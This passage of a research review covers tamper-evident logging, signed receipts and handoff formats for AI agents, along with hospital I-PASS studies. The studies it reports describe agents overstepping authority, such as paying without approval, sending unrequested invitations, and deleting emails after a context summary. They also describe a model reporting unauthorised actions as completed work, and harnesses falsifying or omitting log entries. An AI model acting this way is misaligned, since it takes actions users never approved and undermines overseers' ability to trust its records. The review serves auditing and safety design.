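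In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) put agents' actions into such trees and publish each root on a public blockchain, linked to the previous root. On synthetic workloads, the full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The researchers calculated from test-network transactions that publishing a root every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history the researchers tried. It is not designed to ensure that the record is complete, and the latest records have no outside protection until the next root is published.

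Those costs are low, but many companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits. They say a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when two companies have already agreed on an auditor. A public chain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust. It holds only the roots, so someone still has to store the records.

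A transparency log is a service that maintains an append-only list of signed statements, often as a Merkle tree. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published as RFC 9943, describes the SCITT architecture for running one. Before the service issues a receipt for a harness's record, it checks the signature and applies its published rules for accepting statements. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, which shows that the record is in the log and needs three hashes in the RFC's example of a log with eight statements. Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

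The architecture requires that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries, and that everyone with access sees the same sequence. A dishonest service could try to break the second rule by giving the company one history and the auditor another, each with valid proofs. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, counters this by having several independent witnesses sign each new state of the log. A reader accepts a new state only after all of them have signed it. This works only if the witnesses really are independent and remain available.

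Birkholz and colleagues say registration proves only that the issuer made the statement and that the log contains it. The statement may still be false, and the order in the log may differ from the order in which issuers signed. An issuer can also register some statements and withhold others, so they advise readers not to accept any signed statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A payment agent that followed this advice would refuse to act on an unregistered approval, so an issuer who kept an approval out of the log would not get the payment made. The company would then depend on the service being reachable, and would have to either trust it with the contents or submit only their hashes.

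### A recorder outside the agent's software

None of these measures reveals an action that never entered the log. Detecting one requires a second record written by someone else. In Zhao's invented example, every external email must pass through a mail gateway. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's records list four. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's records can't be used to distinguish these cases unless they also show which program sent each email, so Zhao calls the fourth email undecidable instead of blaming the agent.

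In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second record could expose false logs from coding agents. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own log, then made it omit a model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A separate program kept its own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and comparing this ledger with the log exposed the omission or invention in every run.

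Comparing the ledger with the log reveals omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and inventions or rewrites, which appear only in the log. In the most careful test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before the runs. The rules caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. They also found real omissions in 15 of those 84, because the harness SWE-agent had left out some of the model's tool calls. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules fixed in advance also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. That number fell to one only after the researchers added exceptions based on what they had seen.

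The ledger has to be 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks, and the researchers' version was 2.78 times their size. Each log format also needs its own short set of comparison rules. Isolating the ledger from the harness is harder, because the harness must have no way to write to the ledger or to reach the model without going through it.

A recorder that receives only messages can also record false information. Dai and colleagues changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log, so the ledger's message record contained the false results. The ledger had separately stored each test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure. Those codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The company that runs the ledger could still falsify it, so the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched.

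These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and the results may not carry over to long business processes. Most companies would have to build the method themselves to try it today. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that only two of the approaches it surveyed protect their records against undetected changes.

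### Receipts signed by the receiving service

The service that carries out an action also sees it, and the agent's operator usually doesn't control that service. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, builds a protocol called Sello on this fact. For the Norvik payment, the receiving service would be the bank:

1. The payment agent calls the bank and presents an authorisation token, a signed credential that also contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner.
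2. The bank checks the token, then makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own key and sends it to a public transparency log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the token, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the contents.

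The agent never holds the bank's signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt. It also cannot redirect a receipt, because replacing the owner's key would invalidate the signature on the token.

The bank encrypts each receipt with hybrid public key encryption (HPKE), a standard method. It uses the owner's public key to set up a fresh secret key for each receipt, then encrypts the contents with that secret key. Only the owner's private key can decrypt the contents, so an owner who loses it can never read the old receipts again. Some information stays visible in the log, including which service signed and a hash of the token. Anyone who has the token can therefore find all of its receipts.

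Sello also deals with one of the clock problems. An attacker who steals a service's signing key can put any date on a forged receipt. Sello therefore has owners use the time the log accepted a receipt, which the service cannot set, to decide whether the receipt came before the key was revoked.

Figuera measured a receipt at 467 bytes. Creating it took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and checking it took about 0.28. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The tests ran on a laptop with a simulated log in the same process, so these times leave out the delay of sending a receipt to a real log. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. The agent then doesn't have to wait for the log, but a service that crashes before submitting the receipt could lose it.

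An owner can't be sure of having found every receipt. An inclusion proof shows only that a particular receipt is in the log, so a log that returned only ten of twenty matching receipts would pass every check on those ten. To reduce this risk, the owner could download the whole log, or services could submit their receipts to several logs. Neither measure helps if the agent acted through a service that issues no receipts, or if the service colludes with the agent's operator.

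The main objection is that services have to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. A bank would have to run new software and manage another signing key to help someone else's auditor. Figuera suggests three ways this could change, none of which has happened yet: regulators could require receipts, payment networks could settle only with services that issue them, or customers might pay more for them.

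In the meantime, companies can use the records that receivers already produce. A bank statement comes from outside the agent's software, and an accountant can check the statement and the agent's log against each other. This would reveal any payment that the agent never logged. Putting the proposal's identifier in the payment reference would make the entries easier to match. Neither a statement nor a Sello receipt from the bank would show whether Ruiz phoned Norvik first, because the bank had no part in that call. The phone system's call log could confirm that someone dialled the number, but not what the person who answered said.

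## Experiments on conditions lost between agents

A correctly signed handoff is of little use to the next agent if it omits a condition on the work. For the Norvik invoice, the payment agent needs to know not to pay until Marta Ruiz has phoned the supplier. In 2026, several research groups tested how often such conditions survive when one agent writes the handoff and another acts on it. Most studied only accidental loss, though *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also simulated deliberate tampering.

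### A blocker that the reviewer had already found

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, ran the most detailed test of unmet conditions. They wrote synthetic office tasks, such as exporting customer data, changing an audit log or sharing documents outside the company. Every task had an unresolved blocker and a fixed list of possible actions. In one task, a user wants to send a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline, but company policy requires a security review first, and the approval is missing.

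In each episode, a reviewer with access to the full policy identified the blocker, and a second model call wrote the handoff. An executor then chose an action using the handoff and the visible parts of the task, without seeing the full policy. The main experiment covers 1,296 episodes from six model configurations. The reviewer found the blocker in every episode, so any failure came after that step.

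Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields:

| Field | Meaning | For the Norvik invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the agent must hold off for now | Do not pay |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Norvik confirms the account by phone |
| Responsible authority | Who can resolve the blocker | Marta Ruiz |
| Fallback | What the agent may do in the meantime | Keep the payment on hold |

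They scored the handoff and the action separately, because a cautious executor might do the right thing with a bad handoff. A handoff preserved the blocker if it still made the action depend on the missing step. It weakened the blocker if it omitted that step, postponed it or turned it into a caveat. A stricter score measured whether the record was complete:

complete = stop status × prerequisite × authority × fallback

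Each field counts as 1 if a program can find it in the handoff and 0 if it can't, so one missing field makes the record incomplete. The action score measures only whether the executor chose something the task forbade.

In the vendor example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. Someone who searched the handoff for "approval" would have found the word and might have concluded that nothing was lost.

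### How the handoffs weakened the blocker

The researchers varied the instructions and context behind each handoff. The table shows the main results.

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Episodes | Blocker weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 336 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ownership deferral: left the approval to someone downstream | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression: shortened it over several simulated steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
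| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case from the past | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Shortened it but kept the fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Ownership deferral replaces a named person's duty with a check that the next agent may or may not make. For the invoice, "Ruiz must phone Norvik before we pay" might become "confirm the bank details if needed". Ownership deferral led to the most forbidden actions, although multihop compression weakened more blockers. One possible reason is that a deferral can make the work look approved, while a summary that has only lost details gives the executor less encouragement to go ahead. In one example, the handoff left in place an old memory note that looked like authorisation. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

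The percentages depend heavily on the experiment's design. The researchers told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats block an action, which favoured the forbidden action once a blocker had become a caveat. The "multihop" handoffs also came from a single model response that simulated a series of steps, so they don't show what happens when separate agents summarise each other's work.

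The choice of model mattered just as much. Across all conditions, including the harmless ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning took the forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. GPT-5.4-mini never did, even though 22.7% of its handoffs weakened the blocker. A company that checked only GPT-5.4-mini's actions would have missed these faulty handoffs.

### Repairing the record or checking before acting

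To separate the effect of the handoff from that of the executor, Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to two executors. They then either restored information in the handoff or left the handoff unchanged and altered the executor's instructions.

| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restored all four fields | 99.2% | 0.0% |
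| Restored all except the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restored all except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Restored all except the authority | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Restored all except the fallback | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Left the handoff alone, asked the executor to check for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The authorisation check prevented almost as many forbidden actions as a full repair, and stricter versions prevented all of them, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. A payment agent that made this check would probably hold the Norvik payment. But another agent that read the same handoff a week later without checking could still pay, and an auditor would find no clear statement of the condition. A company therefore has reason both to check authorisation and to repair handoffs.

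Another test restored one field at a time, in newly written handoffs. With no field restored, the executor took the forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Restoring only the stop label cut this to 0.0%, only the fallback to 10.9%, and only the name of the responsible authority to 21.9%. Restoring only the prerequisite left it at 73.4%, so telling the executor that an approval was missing had little effect unless the handoff also made clear that it had to stop.

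The stop label clearly accounted for most of the repair's effect, but the contribution of the owner's name is much less certain. Leaving the name out of an otherwise full repair caused no forbidden actions, but the original text often supplied it anyway. In 56.2% of those handoffs, the program that checked them could still find all four fields. The repair also replaced the recommended action with the safe fallback, so the executor had a clear alternative whether or not it knew who was responsible. The measurement of ownership was also weak, since the program agreed with the majority of five model judges 65% of the time on ownership, compared with 93% on whether the handoff still made the blocker effective.

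More importantly, the test measured only whether the executor stopped. Each episode ended when the executor chose an action, so nobody went on to seek the missing approval. An agent that left the Norvik payment on hold forever would score as well as one that got Ruiz to make the call. The main reason to name an owner is to get the blocker resolved, so this experiment can't show whether naming one is worthwhile. A better test would continue until someone resolved the blocker or the deadline passed.

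### Facts that do not reach the agent that decides

An agent can only include a blocker in a handoff if it has the facts that trigger the rule. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested whether such facts reach the agent that has to act on them. They simulated a bank that checks customers under anti-money-laundering rules, running 626 episodes across 100 variants of five cases. One arrangement used a single agent for everything, another used three agents in sequence, and the third used an orchestrator that assigned jobs to subagents and saw only their written reports.

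Losses were largest when a fact had to cross two boundaries between agents. With Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, the handoffs omitted a fact that an agent had discovered in 9 of 16 sequential runs (56%) and in 22 of 26 runs with an orchestrator (85%). The single agent lost none of its 16 facts, but it had no handoffs that could lose them. The stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost one fact in 30 with the sequence and one in 18 with the orchestrator, so the 85% is mostly evidence about one weak model.

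Two of the cases show that omitting a fact can cause opposite errors. In the first, the customer's company has a hidden owner whom the bank must screen. If a subagent finds this out but leaves it out of its report, the orchestrator doesn't escalate the case. In the second, the customer has the same name as a politician, but the date of birth and nationality don't match. If the report omits the mismatch, the orchestrator escalates the case unnecessarily. A handoff should include both the remaining doubts and the evidence that settled earlier ones. Otherwise, the next agent may reopen a question that an earlier agent has already answered.

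Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main comparison handled the case correctly from start to finish, and nearly half ended before the agents had finished. The check for lost facts looked for particular strings in the handoff, so it might have counted some paraphrases as losses. Li and Wang recommend specifying what a handoff must contain, but they did not test such handoffs.

### Free text, templates and typed JSON

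*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared handoff formats in a study of privacy. A transcript might show that Alex can't attend a meeting because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and that nobody may mention the appointment in the final note. The next agent needs to know that Alex is unavailable. If the handoff includes the reason, the agent also needs to know about the restriction.

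The researchers wrote 36 such scenarios with 72 restrictions or other qualifications, and a language model scored how well the handoffs kept each qualification. A qualification scored 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if the handoff paraphrased it, 0.35 if the handoff weakened it and 0 if the handoff left it out. The table gives the average scores for each format and model, each based on 36 handoffs.

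| Handoff format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Free text, with an instruction to keep restrictions | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Template with separate sections | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Typed JSON | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |
| One sentence of at most 25 words | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.557 |

Typed JSON, which gives each kind of information its own field, scored higher than free text with only one of the three models and did no better than a simple template with any of them. Most of its lower scores came from paraphrase, which isn't necessarily harmful. The 25-word limit caused far more loss than any choice of format. Almost all of that loss was in the restrictions, while the facts needed for the task still scored at least 0.97.

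Those differences may not hold for long tasks, because the original transcripts averaged only 29 words. The JSON handoffs were several times longer than the text they were supposed to summarise, so the writer didn't have to choose what to leave out.

Clear wording mattered more than format. In a separate test, the researchers passed on the private fact with different warnings and counted how often the next agent disclosed it. GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 44 of 48 cases with no warning, 35 when told to "use discretion", 6 when asked to consider not disclosing it, and 2 when directly prohibited from doing so. The other two models showed the same pattern. This fits the result for Sun's stop label, where the next agent also responded to a clear statement of what it should not do.

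A typed field can still help if its contents are right. When the researchers listed the permitted audiences for each fact, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek-R1-32B disclosed anything private in 48 cases. When they reversed the meaning of the entries, the models disclosed private facts in 44 and 38 cases, respectively. The researchers had filled in the correct lists by hand, so zero disclosures is the best possible result. An agent that had to write the lists from a transcript would make mistakes. With errors in 10% of the entries, each model disclosed private facts in 4 of the 48 cases.

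### Returning to the original request

The condition is often clearest in the user's original request. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, tested whether agents should go back to that request. They wrote 600 office tasks and ran them 90,000 times in total, with different models, arrangements of agents and safeguards. In one task, the user asks the agents to check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but not to issue any payment before the user approves. The payment tool is available throughout, so an agent trying to finish the job can easily issue a payment without approval.

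Without safeguards, single agents took an unauthorised action in 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equal agents in 0.7%. Hierarchies, in which supervisors delegate to workers, completed more of the tasks but took unauthorised actions in 11.7%. With three levels of supervisors, the rate was 19.8%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervisor layer, but they also gave the agents different instructions. They told workers to complete their assignment from end to end and use every relevant tool, and told supervisors not to finish until they had used the relevant tools or consciously ruled them out. The equal agents had no such instructions, so some of the extra violations may come from the pressure to finish.

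A lost condition can't explain most of those violations either. The supervisors had to use a template with headings for the user's authorisation boundary and the current state of authorisation. With Qwen3.7 Plus in the three-level hierarchy, agents took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks, but a model judge found a weakened or missing condition in only 1.3%. When the researchers checked the judge against human labels, it had missed about one loss in six, far too few to account for the gap. In most of these cases, the worker seems to have received the condition and gone ahead anyway.

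By contrast, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led a group made up only of copies of itself, the handoffs weakened or lost the condition in 44.7% of runs, but the agents rarely did anything unauthorised. In hierarchies, the rate of unauthorised action was 1.0%, but it rose to 24.9% when Sol supervised workers that used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. Sol workers were cautious enough that poor handoffs rarely led to unauthorised action, so a company that tested only Sol would have had no warning of the higher rate with cheaper workers.

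The first safeguard keeps the user's permissions outside the handoffs. Before work starts, a separate agent reads the original request and the list of tools, and writes one rule for each tool. The rule sets out what the tool may be used for and whether agents may use it now, only after a later approval, or never. Software then checks every tool call:

decision = the stricter result of the scope check and the approval check

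Each call is allowed, referred to the user or refused under rules that no handoff can change. For the vendor payments, agents could read the invoices and draft the batch right away, but they would need the user's approval to use the payment tool.

The second safeguard sends the same rules down the chain with the work, and each step can narrow them but not widen them. This stopped all unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of required calls and cut task completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The model that narrowed the rules didn't see the original request and often removed permissions that later steps needed. The safeguard based on the original request let some unauthorised actions through, but it blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and cut overall completion by 1.6 points.

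No real user took part. Whenever a safeguard requested confirmation, the software gave it automatically, and the researchers did not count the resulting action as unauthorised. The small reduction in completed work therefore depends on users approving every request. Each combination of task, model and arrangement also ran only once. Even so, the comparison is a good reason to include the exact words of the original condition in a handoff, with a link to their source. A payment agent that receives a vague summary can then check the company's payment rule itself.

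Agents also exceed their authority for reasons unrelated to handoffs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a scheduling task in which 19 of 40 runs contained at least one action the user had not authorised. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent calendar invitations because a tool result contained a field recommending them. Its final response listed the invitations as completed work.

### Longer tasks and conditions from real projects

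The researchers wrote most of these tasks themselves and often prescribed how the handoff would go wrong, so their percentages show how agents respond to particular kinds of damage, not how often that damage happens in ordinary work. A few tests used material from elsewhere. For example, Wang, Goyal and colleagues repeated their measurement on 493 privacy examples written by other researchers. The restrictions scored 0.28 under compression, lower than in their own scenarios, but these examples were still partly synthetic and involved only one agent.

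Better evidence from real projects comes from a closely related problem, in which the harness condenses a single agent's history into a summary and the agent in effect hands work to itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, collected 126 conditions that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the agents' work on those issues. None of the summarising methods kept more than 28.6% of the conditions. In a separate test with a simulated inbox, the user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. Repeating the condition after the summary reduced this to 13. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested newer models on long coding and research tasks, and found that summaries kept what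 the agent could reread from disk but dropped some of the rules it could not reread. Keeping the conditions in a file that the agent can reopen may therefore help.

In real work, conditions also change. In Sun and colleagues' tasks the approval never arrives, so an agent that never dropped a blocker would get a perfect score. In a company, Ruiz might reach Norvik an hour after the handoff, and the payment agent would then need to know that the blocker no longer applied. Sun and colleagues suggest mixing tasks where the blocker should remain with tasks where new evidence or a new approval should remove it.

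## Whether structured notes help whoever takes over

Even if a handoff preserves every condition on the work, the next agent may have to rediscover a lot, such as which files the first agent changed, which tests failed and which ideas were wrong. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much of that effort different kinds of handoff save.

### Coding agents that take over unfinished work

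The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a reported bug in a real software project and hidden tests check the fix. KC and Budathoki picked 75 tasks rated as taking between 15 minutes and four hours. One model, Qwen, started every task. The researchers interrupted it at three fixed points: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result following an edit, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Many runs never reached the third point, so the 75 tasks produced 181 handoffs.

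At each handoff, a successor received the original task and the project files exactly as Qwen had left them. The rest depended on the condition:

- **Repository only:** nothing else.
- **Raw trace:** the full log of Qwen's run up to the interruption.
- **Summary notes:** a free-text summary that Qwen wrote from the log.
- **Structured notes:** a note with fixed fields.

Software filled in half the fields of the structured note from the log and the files: whether the project had changed, which source files had changed, what other files had appeared, the test result after the latest change, the last test command, the evidence from that test, and a label such as "unresolved; needs completion". Qwen wrote the other half: its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the evidence observed, any failures, the remaining uncertainty, what might need undoing, and the recommended next action.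 In the paper's example, the remaining uncertainty is whether the change preserves existing behaviour, and the recommended action is to inspect the failing test, revise the code and rerun the test. The note has no field for the owner of the next step because the successor takes over the whole task.

Three successors (Qwen itself, Gemma and Devstral) handled every handoff in all four conditions, for 724 runs per model. "Agent events" in the table are the successor's actions and the tool results it received. "Prompt tokens" measure all the text it read over the run.

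| Successor | Handoff | Solved | Median agent events | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
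| | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Any account of the earlier work saved effort, cutting median events by 20% to 59% and prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. Most handoffs ran only once per condition, but the saving in events held up when the researchers ran 40 of them three times each. It also held up when Gemma or Devstral started the tasks instead of Qwen.

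The effect on solved tasks was smaller. The raw trace raised the solve rate of all three successors, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. The notes clearly helped only Devstral, and the gains for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance. Structured notes did no better than free summaries. For each successor, the two differed by one or two solved tasks out of 181. KC and Budathoki tested each note as a whole, so it is unclear whether the field for remaining uncertainty made any difference.

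Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, Qwen had already fixed the fault, and the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. With summary notes, Devstral solved a net 17 more tasks, including 13 where it left Qwen's fix intact. With structured notes, it solved a net 19 more, including 10 such fixes. On the 110 unfinished tasks, structured notes raised Devstral's success rate from 13.6% to 20.9%, while Gemma's fell from 17.3% to 16.4%.

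Individual cases show why neither form of note did better overall. In one task, only the successor with a structured note succeeded, because the note recorded the fault, the relevant test and the doubt about Qwen's partial fix. In another, the structured note left the test status unclear and the successor using it failed, while the successors given the raw trace or the free summary solved the task.

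### When the full trace gets in the way

The raw trace often gave the best results, but it made the successor's first prompt much longer. The median prompt was 87,000 characters with the raw trace, and the longest was 471,000. The medians were 9,800 with summary notes and 10,000 with structured notes. The task alone took up about 7,200 characters, so a typical note added fewer than 3,000. The trace still reduced Devstral's total reading more than the notes did, because Devstral needed far fewer steps afterwards. Qwen read less in total with the notes. These totals don't include the work of writing the notes.

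The models in that study were fairly similar in size. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs between cheap and expensive models in 58,000 coding runs, pairing Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The successor always received the edited files, but the researchers varied what information it received about the earlier run. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven interruption points.

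| | Cheap to expensive, Claude | Cheap to expensive, GPT | Expensive to cheap, Claude | Expensive to cheap, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Expensive model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Full trace | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

Ganz and colleagues measured how much of the expensive model's advantage each handoff recovered:

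quality recovered = (handoff − cheap model alone) ÷ (expensive model alone − cheap model alone)

When Luna, the cheaper model, handed over to Sol, the full trace recovered 36% of the advantage and the edited files alone recovered 84%. When Sol handed over to Luna, the full trace recovered 79% and the files alone 53%. A cheap model seems to benefit from an expensive model's reasoning, while an expensive model may follow a cheap one's mistaken reasoning. For the Claude pair, passing the full trace from Haiku to Opus cost $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 and solved more tasks.

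How each study presented the trace may explain part of the conflict with *Handoff Debt*. KC and Budathoki labelled the trace as another agent's history and told the successor to check it. Ganz and colleagues passed it on without mentioning the change of model, so the successor had no warning that the reasoning wasn't its own. Neither study compared the two presentations. Ganz and colleagues also tested only free-text summaries and ran each task once per configuration.

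### A test where fixed fields did better

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for fixed fields. In 739 synthetic tasks, a successor had to continue a conversation, a series of tool calls or a coding report without losing earlier decisions or repeating finished work. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks with structured notes, 42.8% with a narrative summary and 44.7% with the most recent part of the transcript, when all three were limited to the same length. It did best with the full history, at 57.9%.

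Some of the gap between notes and summaries came from the set-up. The length limit cut off some summaries, and for coding reports the writer of the structured notes knew which fields the answer needed. On the 429 tasks without these problems, structured notes still scored 3 points higher out of 100 on average. Successors also had to report the current state of the work, often field by field, which favours notes that already have fields.

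The advantage over the recent transcript also depended on what counted as a pass. Structured notes raised the pass rate for all six models that Li and colleagues tested. When a pass also required the reported order status to be correct, five of the six did worse with the notes, though for four of those five the difference could be due to chance.

Successors sometimes ignored accurate notes. In 19 of the tasks, both the notes and the transcript clearly recorded that an earlier agent had updated a customer's address. Two of the 114 runs with structured notes repeated the update anyway, and none of the runs with the transcript did. Repeating an address update is harmless, but paying Norvik twice would not be, so the harness should refuse a second payment for the same invoice even if the handoff correctly records the first.

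### Keeping both

A short note is quick to read but may omit a detail the reader needs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a coding agent can't recover the exact name of a data field if the orchestrator's paraphrase drops it. For the Norvik payment, the note should copy the invoice number, the account number and the payment condition exactly.

The trace also becomes more useful as work passes between more agents. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of handoffs in which agents passed on rules they had worked out themselves. Most of the loss occurred when an agent summarised an earlier summary instead of the evidence. An agent writing the third handoff should therefore go back to the trace, so the trace needs to be kept until then.

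A successor can receive the trace in its prompt or as a log file to consult, and *AgentBaton* (2026) tested both. When a cheaper model handed over to a more capable one, the log file generally gave equal or better accuracy, usually at a much lower cost. When a more capable model handed over to a cheaper one, the trace usually worked better in the prompt if the first model was GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3, but results for GPT-5.6 Sol were mixed. These findings roughly match those of Ganz and colleagues.

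*ESAA-Conversational* (2026) combines structured notes with a full log. A new agent starts with a short handoff file and lists of decisions and tasks, then reads selected parts of the log when it needs them. For most handoffs, a short note with pointers into the trace seems the best default. A company might include more of the trace when a cheaper model takes over from a more capable one. The company needs to store the trace for later reviewers anyway.

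### The I-PASS programme in hospitals

The coding studies mostly measured success by whether tests passed. Hospitals have measured whether better handoffs reduce harm to patients, most notably with I-PASS, a programme for doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. The name stands for the five parts of a handoff, which the right-hand column applies to the invented Norvik case.

| Part | In a hospital | For the Norvik payment |
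|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | High risk, because the bank account is new |
| Patient summary | What led to admission, what has happened since and the current plan | The goods arrived and the price is right, but nobody has confirmed the account |
| Action list | Tasks to do, or an explicit "nothing to do" | Marta Ruiz phones Norvik by 15:00 on 18 September |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | If Norvik denies the change, Jonas Weber freezes the supplier file |
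| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the handoff | The payment agent states that it will hold the €18,400 until the log contains Norvik's confirmation |

The explicit "nothing to do" is worth copying, because an empty field could also mean the sender forgot to fill it in. The receiver's restatement goes further than the accepted handoff in CHAP, because a receiver can accept a message without understanding it.

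Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS with trainee doctors on children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). At each hospital, they measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then measured errors for another six. Research nurses searched patient records, incident reports and staff reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each one without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme.

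Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study only compared results before and after, so something else that changed at the hospitals could have caused part of the improvement. The researchers reduced this risk by starting at different times in different hospitals and comparing the same months of the year. Harm that better care could not have prevented stayed about the same (3.0 and 2.8 per 100), so a general change in the patients or the counting is less likely. However, the nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were in.

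Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but error rates fell significantly at only six. The two hospitals with the highest initial error rates account for much of the overall drop. Without them, errors fell from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions, or 13%. Medication errors, which made up almost half of all errors at the start, hardly changed.

### Later studies of I-PASS

The same group then extended the programme to 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults or children on general wards. Trainee doctors reported 47% fewer harms from poor handoffs after the programme (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*). The share of written handoffs with all five parts rose from 10% to 74%, and the share of spoken handoffs in which the receiver restated the information well rose from 31% to 83%.

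This is weaker evidence on harm than the first study. It had no control group, and the doctors who reported the harms had taken the training themselves. The hospitals had applied to take part, so they may have been unusually motivated. Several researchers hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

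Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the programme began, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. Those outcomes depend on much more than handoffs, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

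Hospitals also struggle to keep staff using structured handoffs. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this I-PASS's most evident limitation. It cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

### What carries over to agents

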